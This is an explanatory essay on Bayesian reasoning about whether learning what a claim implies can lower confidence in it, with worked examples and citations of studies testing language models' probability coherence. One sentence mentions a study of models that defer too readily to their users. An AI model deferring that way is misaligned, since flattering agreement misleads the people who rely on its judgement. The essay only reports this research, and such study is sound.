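# Should learning what a claim implies ever lower confidence in it? The theory, and tests on language models

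## What does it mean to learn what a claim implies?

One claim implies another when the second has to be true if the first is. "Anna has a beagle" implies "Anna has a dog", because every beagle is a dog. People often test a claim by checking what follows from it, and they give it up when something that follows turns out to be false. Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how strongly we should believe things and how evidence should change that, provides exact rules for this. Researchers now test whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, follow the same rules. They can do this without knowing which claims are true. If a model becomes less sure that Anna has a beagle after learning that she has a dog, we can tell it has made a mistake without knowing anything about Anna.

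The phrase "learning what a claim implies" is ambiguous, though, and the rules differ from one reading to the next.

### Credence, entailment and conditioning

A credence is a degree of confidence in a statement, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose a neighbour has credence 0.2 that Anna has a beagle (H) and 0.5 that she has a dog (E). H entails E, meaning that H cannot be true while E is false. That leaves three possibilities: Anna has a beagle (0.2), she has a dog but no beagle (0.3), or she has no dog (0.5). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides the possibilities this way for any claim and its consequence.

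These credences are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. None is negative, the credences in the three possibilities add up to 1, and the credence in any statement is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. The credence in "Anna has a dog" is therefore 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. That sum includes the credence in "Anna has a beagle", so nobody with coherent credences can be more confident that Anna has a beagle than that she has a dog.

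Now the neighbour learns that Anna does have a dog. The probability of H given E is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{P(E)}$$

and because every situation with a beagle is a situation with a dog, the top of the fraction is just P(H). The result is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Conditioning means adopting this number as the new credence in H. It amounts to two steps: set the possibility without a dog to zero, then scale up the other two by a common factor until they sum to 1, so that 0.2 and 0.3 become 0.4 and 0.6.

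Conditioning on E is right only for someone who has learned E and nothing more. If the neighbour asks a friend whether Anna has a beagle and the friend answers "well, she has a dog", the neighbour has learned E and also that the friend avoided saying yes. That avoidance may well be evidence that Anna doesn't have a beagle.

Entailment is also stricter than the everyday word "implies". If Anna has a beagle, she probably buys dog food, but she might cook for the dog instead, so having a beagle doesn't entail buying dog food. When a claim doesn't entail the evidence, learning the evidence can raise or lower confidence in the claim. Mortality figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrate this. Of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, about 0.9% died that year, compared with 8.2% of those aged 75 or over. Learning that a randomly chosen American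 was 75 or over therefore raises the credence that the person died about ninefold, and learning that the person was younger cuts it by more than half. Dying that year doesn't entail being in either age group, so the direction of the change depends on the mortality figures rather than on logic alone.

### Why credences ought to be coherent

The best-known argument comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who tied credences to bets. Someone with credence 0.6 in a statement should think 60 cents a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A second neighbour is incoherent, with credence 0.6 in the beagle and 0.5 in the dog. A bookmaker sells this neighbour a beagle ticket for 60 cents and buys a dog ticket from them for 50 cents.

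| What is true | Beagle ticket, bought at 60¢ | Dog ticket, sold at 50¢ | Neighbour's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna has a beagle | +40¢ | −50¢ | −10¢ |
| She has another kind of dog | −60¢ | −50¢ | −110¢ |
| She has no dog | −60¢ | +50¢ | −10¢ |

The neighbour loses money whatever is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) constructs the same pair of bets against language models. In separate chats, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an 80% chance that Russia would control at least 75% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, but only a 60% chance that it would control at least 70%. At those prices the model would lose at least 20 cents on every pair of one-dollar tickets.

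A related argument, from David Lewis and Paul Teller, supports conditioning. The first neighbour gives 0.2 to the beagle and 0.5 to the dog. If a bookmaker knows that this neighbour would drop to 0.1 on the beagle after learning that Anna has a dog, the bookmaker can guarantee the neighbour a loss using bets the neighbour considers fair. The neighbour first pays 40 cents for a beagle ticket that the bookmaker will refund if there is no dog, and 15 cents for a second ticket worth 30 cents if there is one. If Anna has a dog, the neighbour then sells a beagle ticket for 10 cents, which cancels the one bought for 40. The neighbour has lost 30 cents on the beagle tickets and gained 15 on the other, for a total loss of 15 cents. If Anna has no dog, the beagle ticket is refunded and the neighbour still loses the 15 cents paid for the second ticket.

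According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, this proves less than it seems to. An incoherent person can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker, and a generous bookmaker could reverse every bet and give the person a sure gain. Many philosophers therefore treat the bets as a sign that the person's prices cannot all be fair.

An argument from accuracy suits language models better because it doesn't rely on bets, which most of them never place. It measures the error of each credence as its squared distance from the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The incoherent pair, 0.6 that Anna has a beagle and 0.5 that she has a dog, has a total error of 0.41 if she has a beagle and 0.61 otherwise. If both credences are 0.55, the total error is 0.405 with a beagle, 0.505 with another dog and 0.605 with no dog. The coherent pair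 is closer to the truth in every case, so the incoherent neighbour could have been more accurate without learning anything more about Anna.

Neither argument shows that an incoherent person is being careless. Someone who has never heard that beagles are dogs could sensibly hold 0.6 and 0.5. Learning that beagles are dogs is a different case from the neighbour learning that Anna has a dog.

### Four events under one name

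"Learning what a claim implies" can name any of the following.

| Event | Example | How confidence in the claim may move |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that the consequence is true | Anna does have a dog | Up or not at all |
| Discovering that the claim entails the consequence | Beagles turn out to be dogs | Up or down |
| Learning that the consequence is false or doubtful | Anna has no dog, or probably none | Down, and to zero if the consequence is false |
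| Merely meeting the consequence | Somebody asks whether Anna has a dog | Not at all, unless the mention is itself evidence |

The classic example of finding that a consequence is true comes from the solar eclipse of 1919. General relativity entails that the Sun bends light, Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the bending, and physicists became more confident in the theory. Confidence should rise more when the consequence is more surprising. If the neighbour's credence in the dog had been 0.25 instead of 0.5, the news would have raised the credence in the beagle from 0.2 to 0.8.

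In 1915 Einstein worked out that his new theory entailed an oddity in the orbit of Mercury that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He had no new observations, but he rightly became more confident in the theory. Discovering an entailment can also lower confidence. A person who thinks "beagle" names some sort of cat, and who knows that Anna is allergic to dogs, should become less confident that Anna has a beagle after looking the word up. Standard theory has trouble describing either case because it treats the ideal reasoner as logically omniscient, which means the reasoner already sees every entailment.

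Doubt about a consequence limits how confident someone can be in the claim that implies it. Suppose the first neighbour hears that Anna's landlord forbids pets, and so lowers their credence that she has a dog from 0.5 to 0.1. Their credence that she has a beagle must then fall from 0.2 to 0.1 or lower.

A mention is the easiest of these events to mistake for learning, especially in experiments where everything reaches the model as text. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave language models the same sentences both as "something else you learned" and as something that "someone said". Each sentence made a hypothesis more or less likely but did not follow from it. In 13 of 15 model set-ups, the models' probabilities moved 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less in the expected direction under the "someone said" wording. Some discount is reasonable, because a person who hears a report learns that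 someone made it, but not whether it is true. So the rule for true consequences covers "Anna has a dog" but does not automatically cover "someone said that Anna has a dog". A test of the rule has to make clear that the consequence is true.

### Consequences and premises

A consequence of a claim follows from it, whereas premises are statements from which the claim follows. If the claim is "Anna has a beagle", then "Anna has a dog" is a consequence, and "Anna has Rex" and "Rex is a beagle" are premises. The two are easy to confuse because both relations are entailments, and many experiments on language models supply premises.

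*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduces a system of this sort, REFLEX. It asks a model why a candidate answer might be true and collects sentences that together entail the answer. For "giraffes give live birth", the model produces "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal". If both sentences are certain, so is the claim, but the claim can still be true if one of them is false. For example, platypuses are mammals that lay eggs, so "mammals give live birth" is false as a universal rule, but giraffes do give live birth.

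If a consequence of a claim is false, the claim is false too, but learning that a consequence is true usually doesn't settle whether the claim is. One premise of a two-premise argument for the claim guarantees neither its truth nor its falsity, so learning that premise may raise or lower confidence in the claim, depending on what else one believes. An experiment in which a model's confidence falls after it reads one premise therefore doesn't show that the model breaks the rule that learning a true consequence should never lower confidence in a claim.

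Philosophers of science have run into the same difference. Hypothetico-deductivism is an account of evidence that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) describes as "deduction-in-reverse". In its simplest form, evidence supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis entails the evidence. This gives an odd result when the evidence is a premise that entails the hypothesis. Seeing a black swan proves that black swans exist, but the sighting is neutral on the simple account because "black swans exist" does not entail that this particular bird is a black swan. Probability theory avoids this result by treating the sighting as conclusive and a true consequence as weaker support.

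Whether a statement is the claim or a consequence depends on which belief is being tested. In the REFLEX example, "Giraffes give live birth" is the claim. For someone who knows that giraffes are mammals and is testing the rule that all mammals give live birth, the same statement is a consequence.

### What it means for a model to believe a claim

Kassner and colleagues use a deliberately simple definition: a model believes a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. They mention a stricter version, which also requires the model to say yes to the statement's paraphrases and implications. The stricter version would not work in a test of coherence, because no model could count as believing a claim while rejecting what it implies. If a model said that an animal is a beagle but denied that it is a dog, it would not count as believing that the animal is a beagle.

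A yes-or-no answer can't show confidence falling from 0.95 to 0.6, so most of the relevant experiments use probabilities. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models that defer too readily to their users, treats the probability estimates that researchers elicit from a model as its beliefs, without assuming that the model has matching internal states. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) adopts the threshold view from philosophy, on which believing a statement means giving it a high enough probability.

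*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a single underlying belief can predict a model's various answers. Models gave 16 different outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets, on each of 500 cases in each of three fields, one of which was screening for kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single hidden number for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. This worked well for the most capable models, and the answer to one plain request for a probability provided over 90% of the predictive power. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. "It believes H to degree 0.8" is therefore a useful summary of a strong model's behaviour, whether or not the model has a mind.

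Researchers use credences in two kinds of test. In a static check, they ask for credences in H and E separately and see whether the credence in H is higher. In an update check, they ask for the credence in H before and after supplying E.

Either check needs a readout, a way of taking a credence from the model, and there are four in common use:

- A stated number is what the model writes when a prompt asks how confident it is, such as the "73%" in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026).
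- Token probabilities are the chances that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, so that an experimenter can look up the chance of "yes" after a question, a method that *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) contrasts with asking for a number.
- Repeated sampling puts the same question many times, with some randomness in the replies, and takes the share that agree as the credence.
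- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to estimate whether the model represents a statement as true.

The choice of readout matters because different readouts can give different results for the same model. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found that stated confidence in five small models was almost uncorrelated with the readouts from sampling and probes.

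## Can a true consequence ever count against a claim?

A true consequence can't count against a claim for someone who becomes certain of the consequence and learns nothing else. A three-line proof shows this for every claim and every coherent set of credences. These conditions are rarely met, though. Confidence in a claim can rightly fall if the person is still unsure of the consequence, if the consequence doesn't strictly follow from the claim, or if the person learns something else along with it.

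Most of what follows uses one example. A small class has taken a hard exam, and a parent is waiting for the results. The claim (H) is "every student passed", and its consequence (E) is "at least one student passed". The parent has credence 0.3 in H and 0.6 in E, which leaves 0.3 for "some passed and some failed" and 0.4 for "nobody passed".

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that H entails E and that P(E) is above 0. As with the beagle and the dog, H is never true without E, so P(H and E) is simply P(H). The formula for P(H|E) therefore gives

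$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)}{P(E)} \geq P(H)$$

because P(E) is at most 1, and dividing by a positive number no greater than 1 never makes a credence smaller. When the parent learns that at least one student passed, their credence that everyone did goes from 0.3 to 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. It would have stayed where it was only if P(H) had been 0 or P(E) had been 1.

The same result follows from thinking about averages. Before the news, the parent's credence in H has to equal the average of the credences they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is:

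$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

If nobody passed, H is false, so the second term is zero and the sum is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Since learning that nobody passed would lower the probability of H, learning that somebody passed must raise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on confirmation applies this reasoning to a psychiatrist who treats a child's report of abuse as evidence of the father's guilt, but would have treated a denial the same way. At most one of the two answers can raise the probability of guilt.

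The proof doesn't depend on where the 0.3 and the 0.6 came from. People who start with different credences will disagree about how strongly the news supports the claim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Bayes' theorem points out, they will still agree that it supports the claim, unless they were already certain about the claim or the evidence.

### Why surprising consequences count for more

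Learning that a consequence E of H is true multiplies the credence in H by 1/P(E). A more surprising consequence therefore raises that credence more, because it rules out more possibilities. A consequence that was already certain rules out nothing and leaves the credence in H unchanged.

Suppose that heart attacks always cause both severe chest pain and shortness of breath. Chest pain is then much better evidence of a heart attack, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simply because fewer people have it. Varied evidence is valuable for a similar reason. Finding a certain gene in both tigers and elephants supports "all mammals carry it" more than finding it in tigers and lions, because animals as different as tigers and elephants are less likely to share a gene.

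If a claim's consequences keep coming true, they can't stay surprising forever. Suppose a claim H starts with a probability of 0.3 and its first consequence has a probability of 0.5. Once that consequence comes true, H's probability rises to 0.6. The next consequence must then have a probability of at least 0.6, since it is true whenever H is. *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* (Earman and Salmon, 1992) presents a proof by Harold Jeffreys that anyone who gives a general law some credence above zero must become almost certain of the next instance as successful instances accumulate. Each new success then adds almost nothing to the law's probability.

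It may seem wrong that a consequence everyone already accepts should count for nothing. Alan Hájek and James Joyce, in a survey called *Confirmation*, reply that "how good is this evidence?" can mean two things. It can mean how far the news moves the credence, or how much the credence depends on the evidence being true. A parent with credence 0.99 in E and 0.495 in H gains only 0.005 on learning E, but would fall all the way to zero on learning that E was false. Well-established evidence can therefore matter a great deal to a claim without raising confidence in it any further. (Discovering that a claim entails something already known is a different event, with its own rules.)

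### The hypothetico-deductive account

Hypothetico-deductivism, the view that a hypothesis gains support from evidence it entails, describes a common way of testing theories. *Hypothetico-Deductive Confirmation* (Sprenger, 2011) illustrates it with Thomas Young's double-slit experiment. The hypothesis is that light behaves like a wave. The background assumptions are that a beam passes through two slits and lands on a screen, and that waves passing through two slits interfere. The hypothesis and these assumptions together entail that alternating light and dark bands will appear on the screen. The bands do appear, so the hypothesis gains support.

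In Sprenger's definition, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H relative to background assumptions K if H and K are consistent, H and K together entail E, and K alone doesn't. This is a yes-or-no test, and the theorem adds an amount. If a person takes K for granted, learning E divides their credence in H by P(E). If K alone entailed E, P(E) would be 1 and learning E wouldn't change their credence in H, which explains why the definition excludes that case. Earman and Salmon call the result the "kernel of truth" in the hypothetico-deductive method.

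Sprenger doesn't think that probability makes the older account redundant. Scientists often agree on how strongly an argument supports a theory while disagreeing about how probable the theory is, and it is hard to explain that agreement with a calculation that starts from each scientist's own credences. This is a fair objection about how much their confidence changes, but it doesn't affect the direction of the change, which is the same for all of them.

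### Irrelevant additions

If H entails E, then so does H combined with any other statement X. By the theorem, learning E therefore raises confidence in "H and X", even if X is irrelevant. In Sprenger's example, the bands on Young's screen support the statement "light is an electromagnetic wave and Earth is a disc". Philosophers first used such cases against hypothetico-deductivism, but Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, concede that Bayesians have the same problem whenever the hypothesis entails the evidence.

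To see what happens, let X be "a fair coin will land heads tomorrow".

| Statement | Before the news | After learning that at least one student passed |
|---|---|---|
| Every student passed | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| The coin will land heads | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Every student passed and the coin will land heads | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The coin gains nothing. The combination becomes more probable only because half of it does.

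Maher (2004), in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction*, argues that there is no problem to solve, because the intuition behind the objection is false. When a fair coin is tossed twice, the probability of two heads starts at 1/4 and rises to 1/2 once the first toss lands heads. Few people would find that absurd, even though the two tosses are independent.

Hawthorne and Fitelson try instead to show that the irrelevant addition weakens the support. Their proof covers any X that doesn't change how strongly H predicts E, as long as H doesn't already make X certain. On two common measures, "H and X" then gets less support than H alone. In the table, the credence in "H and X" rises by 0.10, compared with 0.20 for H. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of E if the statement is true divided by the probability of E if it is false, is about 1.9 for "H and X" and 2.3 for H. On a third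 measure, the new credence divided by the old, the two get equal support, because both credences grow by a factor of 5/3. Pitts (2011), in *Irrelevant Conjunction and the Ratio Measure or Historical Skepticism*, argues that equal support is the ideal result, since the irrelevant part gains nothing.

Defenders of the hypothetico-deductive account have tried to block the combination altogether. In the 1990s Gerhard Schurz proposed ignoring any part of a hypothesis that could be replaced by an arbitrary statement without spoiling the deduction. "Earth is a disc" can be replaced in this way, so it is ignored. But Sprenger explains that rewording a statement can change the verdict even when the meaning stays the same. Schurz (2020), in *Tacking by Conjunction, Genuine Confirmation and Bayesian Convergence*, offers a stricter notion of support based on probability, which requires evidence to raise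 the probability of the parts of a claim that go beyond the evidence. On this account, "at least one student passed" gives no genuine support to "at least one student passed and the coin will land heads", although it raises credence in that combination from 0.3 to 0.5.

These disputes are about what should count as "support". All sides accept the arithmetic, so anyone asking only whether confidence should rise or fall can use Maher's answer.

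### Support doesn't reach everything a claim implies

Evidence E can raise confidence in H and still lower confidence in something else that H implies. For example, "every student passed" implies "either every student passed or nobody did". Learning that someone passed raises the parent's credence in the first statement, but lowers their credence in the second from 0.7 (0.3 + 0.4) to 0.5.

Karl Popper and David Miller built an objection on this pattern. Any H is equivalent to "H or E" together with "H or not E". Learning E proves "H or E" and, unless E also proves H, lowers the probability of "H or not E". Popper and Miller took "H or not E" to be the part of H that goes beyond the evidence, and they concluded that the rise in H is not real inductive support. Earman and Salmon report a reply from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Suppose the claim is that every item in a series has some property,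 and the evidence is that the first ten do. The part of the claim that goes beyond the evidence is surely that the remaining items have the property, not "H or not E". Jeffrey's choice is more natural, and the credence in H rises on either view.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a less contrived case, the news that one company in an industry increased its revenue. This supports the claim that every company in the industry did, but it may make growth at a particular rival less likely, because the first company may have taken the rival's customers. Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, with credence 0.2 that both grew, 0.4 that only A did and 0.4 that only B did. Learning that A grew raises the credence that both did from 0.2 to 1/3, but lowers the credence that B did from 0.6 to 1/3. So a true consequence can count against another consequence of the same claim, though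 never against the claim itself.

### When the consequence is still uncertain

Conditioning is for people who have become certain of E. Jeffrey objected that evidence is often too vague for that, and he proposed a more general rule. If an experience changes the credence in E to some new value q, and affects everything else only through E, then

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = q\,P(H \mid E) + (1 - q)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

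When H entails E, the second term is zero, so the new credence in H is q × P(H|E).

Suppose the parent phones the school and asks whether anyone passed, but the line is too bad to tell whether the answer was "yes" or "no". If it sounded more like "no" and their credence in E drops to 0.4, their credence in H, that everyone passed, should fall to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If it sounded more like "yes" and their credence in E rises to 0.9, their credence in H should rise to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Their credence in H should stay the same only if their credence in E stays at its old value of 0.6.

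So confidence in a claim can properly fall even when its consequence is true, because the evidence about the consequence may be misleading. For example, the school may have said "yes" and the parent misheard. Confidence can also properly fall when the consequence is still likely, but less likely than before. If a parent was 95% sure that someone passed, and a bad line leaves them only 80% sure, they should become less confident that everyone did.

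The condition that everything else changes only through E is easy to break. Seeing several students leave the school in tears would lower the parent's credence that anyone passed, but it would also make it less likely that everyone passed, even if someone did. P(H|E) would then no longer be 0.5, so the parent couldn't find the new P(H) by multiplying the new P(E) by 0.5.

### When the claim only nearly entails the evidence

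Suppose that 97% of the dogs in a town have had a rabies vaccine, but only 95% of its beagles. If 30% of the town's dogs are beagles, what should someone think on learning that Anna's dog has had the vaccine? Being a beagle makes the vaccine very likely without guaranteeing it. For any evidence, the ratio of the new credence to the old is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(H)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}$$

Entailment makes P(E|H) equal to 1, which gives the theorem again. Here the ratio is 0.95 / 0.97, so the credence that Anna's dog is a beagle should drop from 0.30 to about 0.294. A tester who had listed "beagles have had the vaccine" as an implication would wrongly mark that drop as an error.

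Such drops are limited because P(E) can't exceed 1, so the ratio P(E|H)/P(E) can't be lower than P(E|H). If the claim makes the evidence 95% likely, credence in the claim can lose at most 5% of its value, for example by falling from 0.30 to 0.285. A drop from 0.30 to 0.20 would be correct only if the claim made the evidence no more than two-thirds likely, and few people would mistake such a weak link for an implication.

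Near-entailment is common in science because few theories entail an observation on their own. "Light is a wave" entails nothing about Young's screen without assumptions about the slits and the beam. If a physicist is 95% sure of those assumptions, the wave theory only nearly entails the bands. The theorem then guarantees that seeing the bands raises the probability of the theory and the assumptions together, but not of the theory alone.

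### When a person learns more than the consequence

"Light is an electromagnetic wave" entails the statement "either bands appear on the screen or the Eiffel Tower is 324 metres high". Sprenger uses such statements as another objection to the hypothetico-deductive account, under which looking up the tower's height would confirm a theory of light. Probability theory avoids the problem because it requires people to condition on everything they have learned. Someone who looks up the tower learns its height as well as the either-or statement, and the height has no bearing on light.

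Evidence against a claim can also show that one of its consequences is true. "Every student passed" entails "either every student passed or the teacher is crying". A parent who sees the teacher crying learns that this consequence is true, but should become less confident that every student passed.

A puzzle in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* gives an extreme case. Three people, Ben, Carla and Dev, leave a room, and the claim is that each of them has somebody else's hat. If they picked up the hats at random, the claim has a probability of 1/3, because it is true in two of the six possible arrangements. It entails that Ben has somebody else's hat and that Carla does too. Learning only those two facts raises its probability to 2/3. But if we learn that Ben has Carla's hat and Carla has Ben's, the claim must be false even though both consequences are true,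 because Dev has his own hat.

How a person got the evidence can matter as much as the details. According to Hájek and Joyce, an instance is guaranteed to support a generalisation only if the person learns nothing else relevant. They describe a case, from the statistician I. J. Good, in which a black raven counts against "all ravens are black". A flock of 1,000 birds contains either 950 ravens, of which 949 are black, or 10 ravens, all of them black. Each possibility starts with a credence of 0.5. A bird picked at random turns out to be a black raven. The chance of that was 94.9% if the flock had 950 ravens and only 1% if it had 10, so the credence that all the ravens are black falls from 0.5 to about 0.01. The generalisation entails only that the bird is not a raven of some other colour. Learning just that would have raised the credence, though by less than 0.001.

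Speech adds information in the same way, like the friend's evasive reply about Anna's dog. Suppose a teacher tells the parent, "Some students passed." The sentence is true if everyone passed, but a teacher with such good news would probably have said "all". Let the chance that the teacher says "some" be 0.2 if every student passed, 0.6 if only some did, and zero if nobody did. These figures are invented, but their order is realistic. The probability of hearing the sentence is then

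$$0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.24$$

and the probability that every student passed, given that the teacher said it, is 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25. The parent is now certain that at least one student passed, and is rightly less confident than before that all of them did.

The teacher's statement has two opposing effects. Learning only that someone passed would raise the credence that everyone passed from 0.3 to 0.5. The teacher's choice of the word "some" then lowers it to 0.25, because the teacher is three times as likely to say "some" when only some passed as when everyone did. With these starting credences, the credence falls overall if the teacher is less than 3/7 as likely to say "some" when everyone passed as when only some did.

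If the parent had asked "Did anyone pass?", an honest teacher who could answer only "yes" or "no" would have said "yes" in either case. The parent would then have learned only that E was true, and their credence in H would have gone to 0.5, as the theorem requires.

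## Can discovering an implication lower confidence?

Yes, people often drop a claim after noticing that it implies something absurd. Learning that a consequence is true can't count against the claim, but learning that the claim has that consequence can, because any doubt about the consequence then becomes doubt about the claim. If a person learns only that A isn't true without B, a short proof shows that their confidence in A must fall or stay the same. Everyday "if" sentences and mathematical discoveries usually carry more information than that, so they can also raise confidence in A.

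### An absurd consequence

Maya believes that nobody appears twice in her family tree. This holds as far back as she can check, since her two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents are all different people. She then works out that the number of places doubles with each generation, so forty generations back, about a thousand years ago, the tree has 2<sup>40</sup> places, or roughly 1.1 trillion. Her claim implies that a different person filled each one, but far fewer people than that have ever lived, so she gives up the claim.

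She already knew that everyone has two biological parents and that the world has never held a trillion people, but she had never done the multiplication. Before she did, she might have had credence 0.7 in the claim and almost 0 in its consequence. Those credences are incoherent, which she could see once she did the arithmetic. She could have made them coherent by coming to believe she had a trillion ancestors, but she had much better reasons to reject that than to keep the claim.

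### Logical omniscience

A coherent reasoner could never have Maya's experience. If H entails E, a coherent reasoner must be at least as confident in E as in H, whether or not anyone has noticed the entailment. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses the example "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If this statement is true, it is true in every possible situation, so every statement entails it, including "1 + 1 = 2", and a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If it is false, the same reasoning applies to its denial, so the reasoner's credence in it must be 0. A credence of about 0.1 is sensible for someone who hasn't calculated the digit, but it is incoherent in both cases.

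Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Betting arguments lead to it too, since a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that a customer doesn't can guarantee the customer a loss. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, objects that the requirement makes ignorance of mathematics irrational, but not ignorance of anything else. A person who doesn't know the smallest prime above one million is no less rational than one who doesn't know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

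People aren't logically omniscient, because thinking takes time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways of being unsure what a computer will output. The output might depend on a coin toss that nobody has seen, so that someone has to look at the coin, or on whether a distant digit of π is even, which can be settled by thinking for long enough. Maya's uncertainty was of the second kind, so she could rightly change her mind without observing anything.

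### The proof for "not A, or B"

The simplest way to model the discovery of an implication is to treat it as learning the statement "not A, or B". Logicians call this statement the material conditional, and it is false only when A is true and B is false. (The letters A and B replace H and E here because the link between them may be a matter of fact rather than logic.)

Suppose that someone has credence 0.5 in A, and that P(B|A), which we can call r, is 0.4. They then give 0.2 to "A and B", 0.3 to "A without B" and 0.5 to "not A". Learning the material conditional removes "A without B". The other two add up to 0.7, so the credence in A falls from 0.5 to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. In general,

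$$P(A \mid A \text{ implies } B) = \frac{P(A)\,r}{1 - P(A)(1 - r)}$$

The numerator is the credence in "A and B", the only remaining situation in which A is true. The denominator is the total credence left after ruling out "A without B". The denominator minus r equals (1 − r)(1 − P(A)), which is never negative. So r never exceeds the denominator, and the result never exceeds P(A). The result equals P(A) only if r was already 1 or A was already certain or impossible.

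Karl Popper and David Miller pointed this out in 1983, and some philosophers took it as a sign that the material conditional is a bad model of "if". In *Learning From Conditionals* (2019), Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad reply that the fall in confidence makes sense, because the new information rules out some of the ways A could be true and none of the ways it could be false.

The same information raises the credence in B. How much each credence changes depends on the starting credences in A and B, as these examples show. In them, B at first seems equally likely whether or not A is true.

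| A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

In the third row, as in Maya's case, B is absurd, so confidence in A falls sharply. In the last row, A is so well supported that confidence in B changes more than confidence in A. Two people who accept the same implication can therefore sensibly disagree about whether to reject the claim or accept the consequence.

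### Sue's exam and the ski trip

Igor Douven and Richard Dietz published an apparent counterexample in 2011. Harry sees his friend Sue buying a ski outfit, which surprises him because he knew of no plans for a ski trip. He also thinks she probably failed a recent exam. Then their friend Tom mentions that Sue's father will take her skiing if she passed. Harry remembers the outfit and becomes more confident that Sue passed. He has learned a conditional, and his confidence in its antecedent (the part after "if") has gone up.

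Eva and colleagues answer that Harry has learned two things, the conditional and the fact that Sue bought the outfit. They assume that he already thought a trip more likely if she passed than if she failed. The outfit is evidence of a trip, and a trip is evidence of a pass, so his confidence that she passed rises overall, even though the conditional alone lowers it slightly.

This doesn't quite fit the story, though it does show that the story doesn't refute the proof. Harry had already seen the outfit, and he became more confident only when Tom spoke. Eva and colleagues correctly point out that the order in which a person conditions on two facts doesn't affect the final credence. But on their account, Harry's confidence should have risen in the shop and fallen when Tom spoke. If Harry had seen no connection between the exam and a trip until Tom mentioned one, their method would leave him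 less confident than he was at the start.

Another example from Eva and colleagues suggests a better answer. Sarah and her sister Marian plan to have evening drinks at a hotel, indoors if the weather is bad. Marian says, "If it rains tomorrow, we can't have drinks there." Conditioning on the material conditional would make Sarah less confident of rain, which seems wrong. Eva and colleagues reply that Sarah also learns why Marian said this, which is that something such as a wedding party will keep them out of the indoor area. The wedding has nothing to do with the weather, so once Sarah takes it into account, her confidence in rain doesn't change.

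Harry could do the same with Tom's remark. The obvious reason for the remark is that Sue's father has promised her a trip if she passes. Suppose, using invented figures, that Harry starts with credence 0.3 that she passed, and thinks she would buy an outfit with probability 0.8 if she were going skiing and 0.05 if she weren't. In one version he gives the trip a probability of 0.4 if she passed and 0.1 if she failed, and in the other he gives it 0.2 either way. His credence that Sue passed should then be as follows.

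| What Harry takes into account | If he already linked the trip to the exam | If he saw no link |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The outfit | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| The outfit and the material conditional | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| The outfit and the father's promise | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The promise makes the outfit much better evidence that Sue passed, because it means she is certainly going skiing if she did. Harry's confidence therefore rises when Tom speaks, as the story requires, and it does so by ordinary conditioning. The proof still holds for the material conditional, but Tom told Harry more than the material conditional.

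### Conditionals that leave room for exceptions

Most everyday conditionals don't guarantee anything. "If you smoke, you'll get lung cancer" means that smoking greatly raises the risk. Learning it doesn't rule out any possibility, so there is no obvious statement to condition on. Eva and colleagues propose that people should adopt the new value of P(B|A) and otherwise keep their credences as close as possible to the old ones. They measure closeness with the inverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

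$$\sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

where P(w) and Q(w) are the old and new credences in each possibility w. Minimising it changes P(B|A) as required and leaves the credence in A alone.

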